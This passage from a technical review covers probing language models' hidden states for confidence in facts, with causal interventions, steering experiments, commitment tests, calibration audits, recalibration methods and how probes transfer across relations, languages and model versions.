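The probe classified most prompted facts as true, but the models often abandoned these facts when challenged. If the probe score measured commitment, the models should have kept most of them. The probe may have correctly identified what the model treated as true while the prompt was in force, and the challenge may then have changed the hidden states. Even so, the score at one moment didn't predict how stable the fact would be.

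A stricter experiment used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 true facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false. They tested each fact with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. When the researchers used synthetic documents to implant the facts, however, the probes missed all the false facts about recent events and three of the five about earlier events.

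Detection doesn't prove that the model secretly disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. The implanted true facts were meant to control for such traces, but may not have done so completely.

Implanted facts also differ from naturally learned ones. Training on many documents about one subject made models mention it in loosely related conversations, and mixing in web pages reduced this but didn't eliminate it. A score that works on implanted facts might therefore be detecting recent, concentrated training, so it also needs testing on false facts the model learned naturally.

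### Do an answer and its confidence depend on the same components?

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) intervened on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters to test whether the parts that produce an answer also determine a probe's confidence. The probe computed P(IK), a score based only on the question, from the last layer's hidden state. They trained it on the share of 32 sampled answers that were correct.

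In one experiment they replaced the tokens of the question's subject with zeros, which removed most of the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original hidden states at one location at a time. If the answer and the confidence depend on the same components, each restoration should bring back the same proportion of both:

(m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀) = (p − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Here m is the probability of the correct answer and p is the probe score after a restoration. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the damaged and undamaged runs. Suppose the damage lowers the probe score from 0.9 to 0.3 and the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.2. A restoration that raises the probe score to 0.6 recovers half the loss, so the formula predicts a probability of 0.5.

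The prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases, on a sample of 100 questions. In a second experiment, Teplica and colleagues switched off one component at a time. Components that affected accuracy also tended to affect the probe, and this relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. This relationship was weaker than in the first experiment, explaining a median of 33% of the variation.

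These interventions change the model's components, not the probe's direction. They show that the answer and the probe score depend on the same earlier processing, but not that the model uses the confidence. If a component recalls facts about Vannevar Bush, switching it off will disrupt both the answer and the score of any probe that detects successful recall. The probe also reads the last layer's hidden state, which limits what it could show about use. That state goes only to the output matrix, so no later layer could act on it.

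The first experiment also left out questions where the correct answer had a probability of 0.05 or less. This removed cases where the model was confidently wrong, which are the most useful for separating commitment from correctness. In some examples outside the main analysis, the probe seemed to follow the processing behind the model's wrong answer, as a commitment score should, but a few examples aren't enough to establish that the probe measures commitment.

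### Predicting whether a model will stand by its answer

A model's acceptance of its own answer on a second look is a better measure of commitment than the answer's correctness. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, state its confidence, judge whether its answer was right, and then answer again. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

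The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the line break after the answer. The table gives the AUROC of these probes at layer 30 and of the best comparison score, which combines measures such as answer probability and stated confidence.

| What the score predicts | Best comparison score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The model accepts its answer, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
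| The model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| A changed answer is correct | 0.475 | 0.614 |

All of these results are correlations. The second row is the most relevant because every answer in it is wrong, and the probe still predicts which ones the model will defend. The paper also gives a lower AUROC of 0.892 for wrong answers. Token probabilities did no better than chance here, with an AUROC of 0.481, while stated confidence reached 0.737. The last row covers 856 answers and shows only a modest ability to predict whether a revision will succeed.

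The probe succeeded partly because it was trained on the model's own later verdicts rather than on whether the answers were correct. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a P(IK) probe, which predicts whether the model knows the answer, and found that the two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.007). A P(IK) probe may therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will stand by its answer. The cosine is weak evidence by itself, since two probes in a space of thousands of dimensions can have nearly orthogonal weights and still give correlated scores.

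#### What the interventions add

For the causal experiments, the researchers measured how well the model tells its right answers from its wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so d′ is zero if the model accepts both kinds equally often. On 1,000 questions, d′ was 1.17. Replacing the answer's tokens with average values reduced it to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the state at the next token had no effect, although probes could predict the verdict there.

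The line break's hidden state therefore holds enough information to recover most of the model's ability to judge its answer. But restoring a whole hidden state brings back everything in it, perhaps including the answer itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate a confidence signal. Averaging out the line break's hidden state had no effect unless the researchers also disabled the last token of the answer, which suggests that the two tokens carry much of the same information. If an intervention at one token has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a signal.

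These interventions covered only the verdict. The link between the line break and later changes of answer remains a correlation.

### Steering a model towards or away from an answer

Declining to answer resembles turning down a bet. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 questions with four options, then repeated them with a fifth option for abstaining. For GPT-4o, confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than question difficulty did. The model abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. This relationship is a correlation, and not a very tight one. A statistical model based on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where zero means no improvement over a constant guess.

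The intervention used Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states are accessible. The researchers chose 50 questions that the model answered correctly. It clearly preferred answering to abstaining on 25 of them, and only slightly preferred it on the other 25. They subtracted the second group's average hidden states from the first group's to get a steering vector. On 500 other questions, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% at one extreme of steering to 7.0% at the other.

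The effect is large, but its interpretation is less certain. The vector came from the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain (option five), so it may contain a tendency to choose or avoid option five. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, but they measured that shift with the same output probabilities that determine which option the model picks. With the starting probabilities fixed, a large enough shift towards the real options is the same thing as a decision not to abstain, so the 67% adds little to the main result.

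Accuracy gives another reason for caution. When steering made the model abstain most, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When it abstained least, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If steering had only raised the confidence the model required before answering, we would expect the answers it still gave to be considerably more accurate. A commitment test should therefore use a direction derived without the option of abstaining, and measure behaviour other than abstention.

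### One fact through five tests

Suppose a probe gives the triple (Vannevar Bush, birthplace, Everett) a score of 0.9. The table lists five tests of whether the model is committed to this fact and whether the score reflects that commitment.

| Test | What to do | Result that suggests commitment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Ask for his birthplace in several wordings | Everett each time | Ask the same about an invented person with a similar name |
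| Reversed question | Ask whether Vannevar Bush or Claude Shannon was born in Everett | Vannevar Bush | Swap the order of the names |
| Implication | Ask in which county he was born | Middlesex | Ask separately which county Everett is in |
| Challenge | Claim that he was born in Boston, and give reasons | Everett, even after several turns | Dispute a fact the model surely knows, and one it can only guess |
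| Intervention | Lower the probe score and repeat the other tests | Less stable answers | Shift the hidden state equally far in a random direction |

An open question about who was born in Everett would be too hard, because models often fail to recall a fact in reverse even when they can recognise it. Asking for the state would be too easy, since a model that wavers between Everett and Boston can say "Massachusetts" either way. Asking for the county would distinguish the two, because Everett is in Middlesex County and Boston is in Suffolk County. The model's response to a challenge is weak evidence of whether it is committed to Everett if it gives in to every objection or defends its guesses as stubbornly as its knowledge.

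The paraphrase test also has to use different wordings from those used to compute the score. If the wordings were the same, a score that averages over paraphrases would pass automatically, because it already includes the test's result.

For the intervention, let w be the probe's weights and h the hidden state from which it computed 0.9. The experimenter moves h by a distance a along the probe's direction:

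h′ = h + a · w / ‖w‖

This changes the sum inside the sigmoid by a · ‖w‖. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a sum of about 2.2, and a score of 0.1 to about −2.2, so the sum has to fall by about 4.4. If ‖w‖ = 2, then a = −2.2. The new probe score of 0.1 follows from how a was chosen, so it is not evidence about the model. The experimenter has to run the rest of the model from h′ and see whether it now gives up Everett sooner or names the wrong county more often.

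If the model's answer about Everett becomes less stable, and a random shift of the same size has no such effect, the probe is probably detecting something that supports the answer. If only the model's stated confidence falls, the direction affects how the model reports its certainty. If the model also becomes less certain that Paris is the capital of France, the shift may have made it more hesitant in general. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may hold the same information at another token.

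A single fact is enough to test whether the model is committed to Everett, but testing whether the score measures commitment requires many. The experimenter would run the first four tests on a large set of true and false facts, including some implanted ones. They would then compute the score's AUROC for separating facts the model keeps from facts it abandons, once among the true facts and once among the false ones. A score that reflects commitment should do well in both groups, above all among the false facts. If it does well only when the groups are mixed, it is mainly separating true facts from false ones.

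If the score passes this comparison but the intervention changes nothing, the score could still be a practical estimate of how firmly the model will hold facts similar to those in the test. But there would be no evidence that the model relies on the direction the probe reads, so the score could stop working for other kinds of facts. The first four tests also apply to an output score, but the intervention does not, because an output score has no direction of its own to intervene along.

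## Checking and recalibrating a score before using it

Most people who want confidence scores need to decide which recovered facts to use. Good results in a published study are weak evidence that a score will work on their facts, which may involve other relations, more obscure subjects or different kinds of error. They can check by labelling some of their own facts as correct or incorrect and comparing the labels with the scores. The order of the steps matters because a mistake in choosing or dividing the facts makes every later number unreliable.

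### Fixing the target and the decision

The audit starts by settling what a score of 0.9 is supposed to mean and what will happen to a fact that gets it, so that people don't pick a score because it did well on the wrong measure. Suppose keeping a false triple does 19 times as much harm as discarding a true one. If a triple has probability p of being correct, the expected harm is 19(1 − p) from keeping it and p from discarding it, so it is worth keeping when p is above 0.95. This decision needs a score that is calibrated near 0.95, but miscalibration around 0.3 makes no difference. Someone who wants to send the 1,000 most doubtful triples to human checkers needs a good ranking and can ignore calibration.

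A reply can contain many facts, so it also matters whether a score covers the whole reply or a single fact. In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked models for long answers and split them into single facts. Llama-2-7b's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.14 for whole replies and 0.21 when the researchers averaged over the facts in each reply. Confidence in a whole reply tended to match confidence in its most certain fact. Part of the difference may come from the measure, which also penalizes facts that are true but irrelevant to the question. Even so, a reply that lists 21 triples about Vannevar Bush needs a separate score for each triple.

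### Labelling facts from the same collection

The labelled facts should be a random sample of the collection, drawn before any filtering. A ready-made test about famous people would probably have a higher base rate than a large knowledge base, so a score that looks calibrated on the test could be far too high on the knowledge base. If a relation is rare, one can sample more of it and then weight the results to correct for this. For example, facts from a relation that makes up 1% of the collection but 10% of the sample get a weight of 0.1 in the overall results.

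The labels can be systematically wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that many datasets list only one answer where several are correct. One dataset gives Daniel Bernoulli's field only as physics, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A probe trained on such labels can learn to give low scores to every relation with incomplete answer lists.

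### Keeping related facts together

A probe can look accurate on test facts because its training set contained nearly the same facts. If the training set contains the triple about Vannevar Bush's birthplace and the test set contains a rewording of it, the probe only has to match the two. All wordings of a triple therefore belong in the same set, and so do all triples about the same subject, since the probe may have learned that the model is generally reliable about Vannevar Bush. Marriages need extra care because a knowledge base may list the same marriage under each spouse, and splitting by subject could then put one version in each set.

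Whether the training and test data should contain different relations depends on how people will use the score. If they will use it only to rate birthplaces, one can train and test it on the birthplaces of different people. If they will also use it to rate relations without labels, one should test it on a relation it wasn't trained on, by training on all relations but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each relation.

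Villuri and colleagues did the same with their 30 logical structures, training each probe on 29 and testing it on the one left out. They also chose the layer using only the training structures. For their confidence intervals, they resampled whole structures instead of single conclusions, because conclusions with the same structure tend to be right or wrong together. With recovered facts, one would resample subjects instead of single facts.

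Recalibration needs its own labelled facts. An audit of a probe therefore uses one set to train the probe, another to fit the recalibration and a third to test the result. An output score needs only the last two sets because there is no probe to train.

### Comparing the score with simple baselines

A high AUROC means little until one knows how well much simpler scores would do on the same facts.

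| Baseline | How to compute it | What it means if it does as well as the score |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | Logit for "True" minus logit for "False" | Access to hidden states adds nothing |
| Subject popularity | Wikipedia page views | The score may mainly detect fame |
| Relation frequency | How common the relation is, and how often its training facts are correct | The score may only separate easy relations from hard ones |
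| Answer text alone | A classifier that sees "Everett" but not the subject | The score may detect typical or cleanly written answers |
| Question alone | A classifier that sees the subject and relation but not the answer | The score may only predict which questions the model gets right |

A score can reach a high AUROC even if it depends only on a fact's relation. Suppose a collection has 100 birthplaces, of which 90 are correct, and 100 record labels, of which 30 are correct, and a score gives every birthplace 0.9 and every record label 0.3. There are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of a correct and an incorrect fact. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 of them, the correct fact is a birthplace and the incorrect one is a record label, so the score ranks them correctly. Another 3,000 pairs come from the same relation and are tied, so each counts as half. The AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81, although it is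 only 0.5 within each relation, where every fact has the same score.

Seo and colleagues found this problem in ParaRel, a set of factual questions often used in such studies. LLaMA-3-8B's success rate varied greatly between subject areas and was often close to 0 or 1, so a probe could do well by recognising the subject area. They propose subtracting the performance of a question-only predictor from that of the full predictor and treating the difference as the part that comes from the model. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and the question alone gives 0.75, the difference is 0.10. This difference may understate what the hidden states contain. For example, a model may have learned more about famous people, but with this method that knowledge is all attributed to the question.

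Another check is to test the probe on the answer alone, which shows how much of its performance doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In an experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.962 when the model was given both the premises and the conclusion, and 0.817 when it was given only the conclusion. Many false conclusions contained an added "not", which apparently made them look implausible even without the premises. When the false conclusions instead swapped the roles of two things and kept almost the same wording, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The equivalent test for birthplaces is to give the model "was born in Everett" without a name and see how well the probe still performs.

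### Adding random-label controls

A probe with thousands of weights can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested training a second probe of the same design on random labels. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, this catches probes that have only memorised that "walk" is usually a verb and ignore its role in the sentence. The difference between the two results is called selectivity:

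selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

In an audit of recovered facts, splitting the data by subject stops the probe from reusing memorised labels for individual people. The same relations still appear in both the training and test sets, so the control should focus on relations. An audit can adapt the design of *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), whose probes predict success from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ between positions. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at a position, which preserves the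 position's success rate but randomises which cases count as successes. Compared with the shuffled control, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

For the 200 facts above, one would shuffle the probe's training labels separately among the birthplace facts and the record-label facts. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could reach an AUROC of about 0.81 by recognising which relation a fact involves. If the real probe reached 0.83, it would have learned hardly anything about individual facts.

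Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a random label creates an artificial task, for which the best strategy is to memorise the words seen in training and guess the most frequent label for the rest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so the trained model's hidden states must have helped. Low selectivity is therefore hard to interpret. High selectivity doesn't show that a probe detects truth either. A probe that detects fame would also do much better on real labels than on random ones, so the simple baselines are needed to rule that out.

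### Reporting results by group

Errors can cancel between groups of facts, as they can within a bin. Suppose a score gives 0.8 to 100 birthplaces and 100 record labels, and 95 of the birthplaces and 65 of the record labels are correct. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, because 160 of the 200 facts are correct, but it is off by 0.15 in each relation. Anyone who uses only the record labels would trust them too much. The same can happen with famous and obscure subjects, so the audit should report calibration and AUROC for each relation and each level of popularity.

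Calibration isn't a meaningful measure within a single error type, such as associated hallucinations, because every fact in the group is false. A more useful measure is the share of each type that scores above the threshold. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) does this for a probe that predicts whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer, counting a failure as missed if it scores at least 0.5. The probe missed failures more often when the problem was beyond the model's abilities than when the failure was a near miss. The paper notes that such a probe can still be well calibrated overall, since wrong answers were a minority of the cases used to measure calibration.

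### One bin, worked through

Suppose an audit finds 200 facts with scores around 0.95, and 164 of them are correct. This is 82%, but another 200 facts would give a slightly different share. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share, where p̂ is the observed share, n the number of facts and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p̂ = 0.82 and n = 200, the result is 0.814 ± 0.053, or about 76% to 87%. A share of 95% is well above this range, so the score is overconfident here.

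That conclusion assumes the 200 facts are independent. If they are about only 20 people, with ten facts each, the model may know some people well and others hardly at all. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts per person and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two facts about the same person. With ρ = 0.2, the 200 facts contain about as much information as 71 independent ones. The interval widens to about 72% to 89%, but the score would still be overconfident.

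#### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels could change the conclusion. Let r be the share of correct facts that the judge accepts and f the share of incorrect facts that it accepts. If a bin's true accuracy is t, the judge will accept a share

a = t · r + (1 − t) · f, so t = (a − f) / (r − f)

If the judge accepts 90% of correct facts and 5% of incorrect ones, an observed accuracy of 82% corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.82 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 91%. The same correction moves the ends of the original interval to about 84% and 96%. The interval now includes 95%, so the judge's mistakes could explain most of the apparent overconfidence.

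Error rates like these are realistic. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) used GPT-4.1 models to judge answers in six languages, and native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the judge on 90.3% of items. Agreement was lowest in Japanese, where nearly all of the judge's errors were correct answers marked as wrong. An audit that relies on an automatic judge therefore needs people to check a sample and estimate r and f separately.

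#### Bins and sample size

Small bins are nearly useless for high thresholds. If 19 of the 20 facts in a bin are correct, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. Estimating an accuracy near 95% to within two percentage points takes about 450 facts. Even the new GPTKB's base rate of 94.5%, which comes from 200 checked triples, has an interval of about 90% to 97%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) has a related problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating language models that judge answers, notes that the ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. The bias arises because chance differences between score and accuracy add to the ECE in whichever direction they fall, instead of cancelling out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score is about 0.8 for each of 200 facts, and we sort the facts into 20 bins of ten. By chance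 alone, a bin's accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, so the measured ECE will be about 0.10 instead of zero. With 2,000 facts in the same 20 bins, it will be about 0.03.

A score can also have a low ECE and still be uninformative. Kyriakou and colleagues included a baseline that uses only the model's accuracy in the training data. Averaged over all languages, its ECE on one test was 0.04, lower than that of any probe they trained for the same model and test in French. But its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. They also describe P(True) as well calibrated, but its ECE in each language was within 0.01 of the model's accuracy on that test. This would happen if P(True) gave nearly every answer a score close to zero.

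Kissling and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged log-likelihoods over the tokens of a sentence, which kept the confidence of one model, opt-1.3b, below 0.5. Such low scores make weak models look well calibrated and accurate ones look worse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore uses the Brier score and the log loss as its main measures, with ECE as a secondary check. Training a logistic-regression probe minimises the log loss, which heavily penalises a false fact with a score near 1.

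### Recalibrating the score

If the ranking is good but the numbers are wrong, one can convert each score to a better one. Most methods start from the log-odds of the score:

logit(s) = log( s / (1 − s) )

The sigmoid function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T:

s′ = σ( logit(s) / T )

A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a new score of 0.81, close to the accuracy of the bin above. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 and corrects overconfidence, while a T below 1 does the opposite. Only T has to be fitted, so the method needs few labels. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, even if only 30% of facts with that score are correct.

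Platt scaling adds a shift b:

s′ = σ( a · logit(s) + b )

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which b is zero. The shift b can correct a score that is too high everywhere. For example, b = −0.85 turns 0.5 into 0.30. The small model that answered YES to every logic question needed a shift like this. Temperature scaling could not have changed its answers, because dividing a positive margin by T leaves it positive.

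Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose three groups of equal size have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and accuracies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Accuracy falls from the first group to the second, so the method merges them and gives both a score of 0.45. The third group gets 0.8. The method can correct almost any smooth or uneven distortion as long as higher scores go with higher accuracy. However, it needs more labels, can fit chance fluctuations in small samples, and gives many facts the same score.

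A modest number of labels can be enough to recalibrate a score. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to scores from answer probabilities on maths questions. Calibration error fell quickly as the number of labelled examples grew, and 50 examples gave a substantial improvement. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that recalibration fitted on one part of a dataset also works on another part. Both results concern new questions of the same kind, so the labels should come from the collection on which the score will be used.

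#### Why a bad ranking stays bad

Suppose a false triple about Obama's birthplace scores 0.9 and a true triple about Vannevar Bush scores 0.7. Any recalibration method that preserves order must give the false triple at least as high a score as the true one. AUROC depends only on such comparisons, so these methods can't put the pair in the right order. At best, isotonic regression can give them equal scores, which counts as half a success in AUROC. For example, in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a study of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, raising the temperature reduced one model's ECE and Brier score, but the AUROC hardly changed and the wrong answers stayed wrong.

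Fitting a separate calibration map for each relation preserves the order of scores within relations but can change it between them. If scores for record labels are too high compared with those for birthplaces, separate maps will improve the overall AUROC without improving it within either relation. Each map needs its own labeled examples.

Closed-set confidence is the other exception. Applying a temperature to the candidates' log-likelihoods before normalising keeps the candidates for each question in the same order, but it can change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose the candidates for one question have shares of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those for another have one share of 0.45 and five of 0.11. The first question has the higher confidence, but with T = 0.5 its top share becomes 0.51 and the second question's becomes 0.77.

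### Correcting for a different base rate

A probe trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect facts will give scores that are too high where most facts are incorrect. Bayes' rule shows how to adjust them. Let π₀ be the base rate in the training data. For a calibrated score s,

s / (1 − s) = [ P(score | correct) / P(score | incorrect) ] · [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio. If it stays the same in a new collection with base rate π₁, only the second bracket changes. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

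logit(s′) = logit(s) + logit(π₁) − logit(π₀)

Suppose the probe gives a fact a score of 0.8, and half of the training facts were correct but only a tenth of the new ones are. The log-odds are 1.39 for 0.8, −2.20 for 0.1 and 0 for 0.5. The corrected log-odds are 1.39 − 2.20 − 0 = −0.81, which gives a corrected score of 0.31. The correction shifts all log-odds by the same amount, as Platt scaling does with a = 1, so it doesn't change the ranking.

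#### When the mix of errors changes

The likelihood ratio stays the same only if the distributions of scores among correct facts and among incorrect facts both stay the same. A different mix of errors breaks this condition. In an invented example, 40% of correct facts, 30% of associated hallucinations and 5% of unassociated hallucinations score about 0.8.

| | Training data | New collection |
|---|---|---|
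| Associated share of errors | 20% | 60% |
| Errors that score about 0.8 | 0.2 · 30% + 0.8 · 5% = 10% | 0.6 · 30% + 0.4 · 5% = 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 / 10 = 4 | 40 / 20 = 2 |
| True accuracy if half the facts are correct | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| True accuracy if a tenth are correct | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The base-rate correction would still give 0.31 for the new collection, although only 18% of these facts are correct. The mix of errors can vary even more. In the study of LLaMA-3-8B that introduced the two error types, associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors for the least popular people and 29% for the most popular. A probe trained on obscure subjects would therefore need new labels, not just a new base rate, before use on famous ones.

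*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* distinguishes this correction for label shift from corrections for covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the new collection contains a different mix of inputs, but inputs of the same kind are correct as often as before. The correction then is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new collection, provided the training data covers everything in it. A difference in accuracy alone cannot confirm the assumptions behind either correction.

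### What happens when people keep only the top scores

Suppose every fact in a collection has an 80% chance of being correct, but a noisy score gives half of them 0.7 and the other half 0.9. The average score is 0.8, which matches the overall accuracy. Someone who keeps only the facts scored 0.9 will expect 90% of them to be correct, but only 80% will be, because selecting high scores also selects facts whose scores are too high by accident.

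A score calibrated on single answers will be too high when people use it to pick the best of several. Suppose each wrong answer has a 5% chance of scoring at least 0.9 by accident. If there are five wrong candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The audit therefore has to repeat the whole selection procedure on labelled questions and check the selected answers.

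A threshold can also look better than it is by luck. If someone tries many thresholds and picks one at which 95% of the kept facts happen to be correct, they need a fresh test set to check that accuracy, because the facts used to choose the threshold can't confirm it.

Filtering also raises the base rate, but the scores don't need correcting for this if a calibrated score is the only thing used to filter. Facts with a score of 0.8 are still correct 80% of the time. If filtering raises the base rate from 0.5 to 0.9, the correction would turn 0.8 into 0.97, which counts the same evidence twice.

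### How well scores transfer

#### Across relations and datasets

Evidence is mixed on whether probes trained on one kind of question work on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that correctness probes fail when the new task differs markedly from the training task, and that combining several probes did not solve the problem. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, for Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements ranked answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, better than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain both general and narrow directions for truth, which could explain such conflicting findings. It cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets gave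 much more reliable results.

The choice of model also matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets without refitting them and measured how far they beat a constant guess. For Llama, the advantage was 18.9 percentage points on the original dataset and 15.2 on the others. For Gemma and Qwen, the transferred probes did worse than a constant guess on average. These figures measure accuracy at a fixed threshold, so they depend on both how well the probes rank answers and how well they are calibrated. Gemma's sharp drops on one dataset might partly come from a different base rate, and a correction could fix that part.

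A probe can even rank false statements above true ones when tested on a new kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements and tested them on statements with "not". Probes in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the simple statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, which means they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers did well on both, but results on the training task did not reveal this difference between layers.

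Calibration usually gets worse when a score is applied to a new task, even a similar one. The forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues had an ECE of 0.044 on its original test questions. On questions based on news from two other outlets, its ECE rose to 0.064 (Sky Sports) and 0.140 (Al Jazeera). The model's stated confidence was less well calibrated on both, with ECEs of 0.089 and 0.178.

Recalibrated output scores have the same difficulty. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that a map fitted on one maths dataset may work on a second even though a map fitted on the second doesn't work on the first. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested Mistral-7B on questions unlike those used for fitting, and temperature scaling removed only part of its overconfidence. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026),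 one method that recalibrates token probabilities did well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when fitted on one maths dataset and used on another. A change of phrasing can cause the same problem. When Villuri and colleagues used a threshold fitted for one phrasing with another, accuracy was 77–83% where the model's bias towards YES was similar for both phrasings and 63–75% where it was very different.

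#### Across languages

Kyriakou and colleagues trained a linear probe on French questions and applied it to five other languages. The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B on two sets of questions, MKQA and Global-MMLU, with the probe reading the last token of the answer.

| Language | MKQA: model accuracy | MKQA: AUROC | MKQA: ECE | Global-MMLU: model accuracy | Global-MMLU: AUROC | Global-MMLU: ECE |
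|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The probe still ranks answers fairly well in most languages. Across all language pairs, Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking is worse when the two languages are less related, while calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs between them. They attribute the calibration errors to the change in base rate.

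The results in the table don't fit this explanation well. On Global-MMLU, accuracy is only five points lower in Russian than in French, but the ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.42. On MKQA, accuracy is the same in Spanish as in French, but the ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.20. The scores given to correct or incorrect answers must have changed, so correcting for the base rate would not be enough.

The length-normalised probability of the answer, an output score, ranked answers more consistently across languages than the probe did. On MKQA, its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.82 in all six languages, while the probe's was 0.64 in Japanese. The output score's ECE was between 0.54 and 0.62, so its raw values should not be read as probabilities. But because it ranks answers well in every language and is always far too high, it is a good candidate for recalibration with a few labels in each language.

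#### Across model versions

A company may replace a model with a new version after someone has trained a probe on the old one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on simple statements, such as which country a city is in. The directions that separate true from false statements were very similar in both versions. When the researchers copied hidden states that carried a fact from the base model into the post-trained model, the fact nearly always had its usual effect. Copying from the post-trained model into the base model often failed, which suggests that post-training adds new representations of facts and leaves the old ones usable.

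That is encouraging for probes that read a finished statement, but less so for probes that read the hidden state where the answer forms. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied base-model probes to post-trained models in a task about who wrote a text. The probes still worked well at the tokens of the text but less well at the answer position. Even with new probes trained for the post-trained models, the answer position contained less usable information in four of six model families on at least one set of texts.

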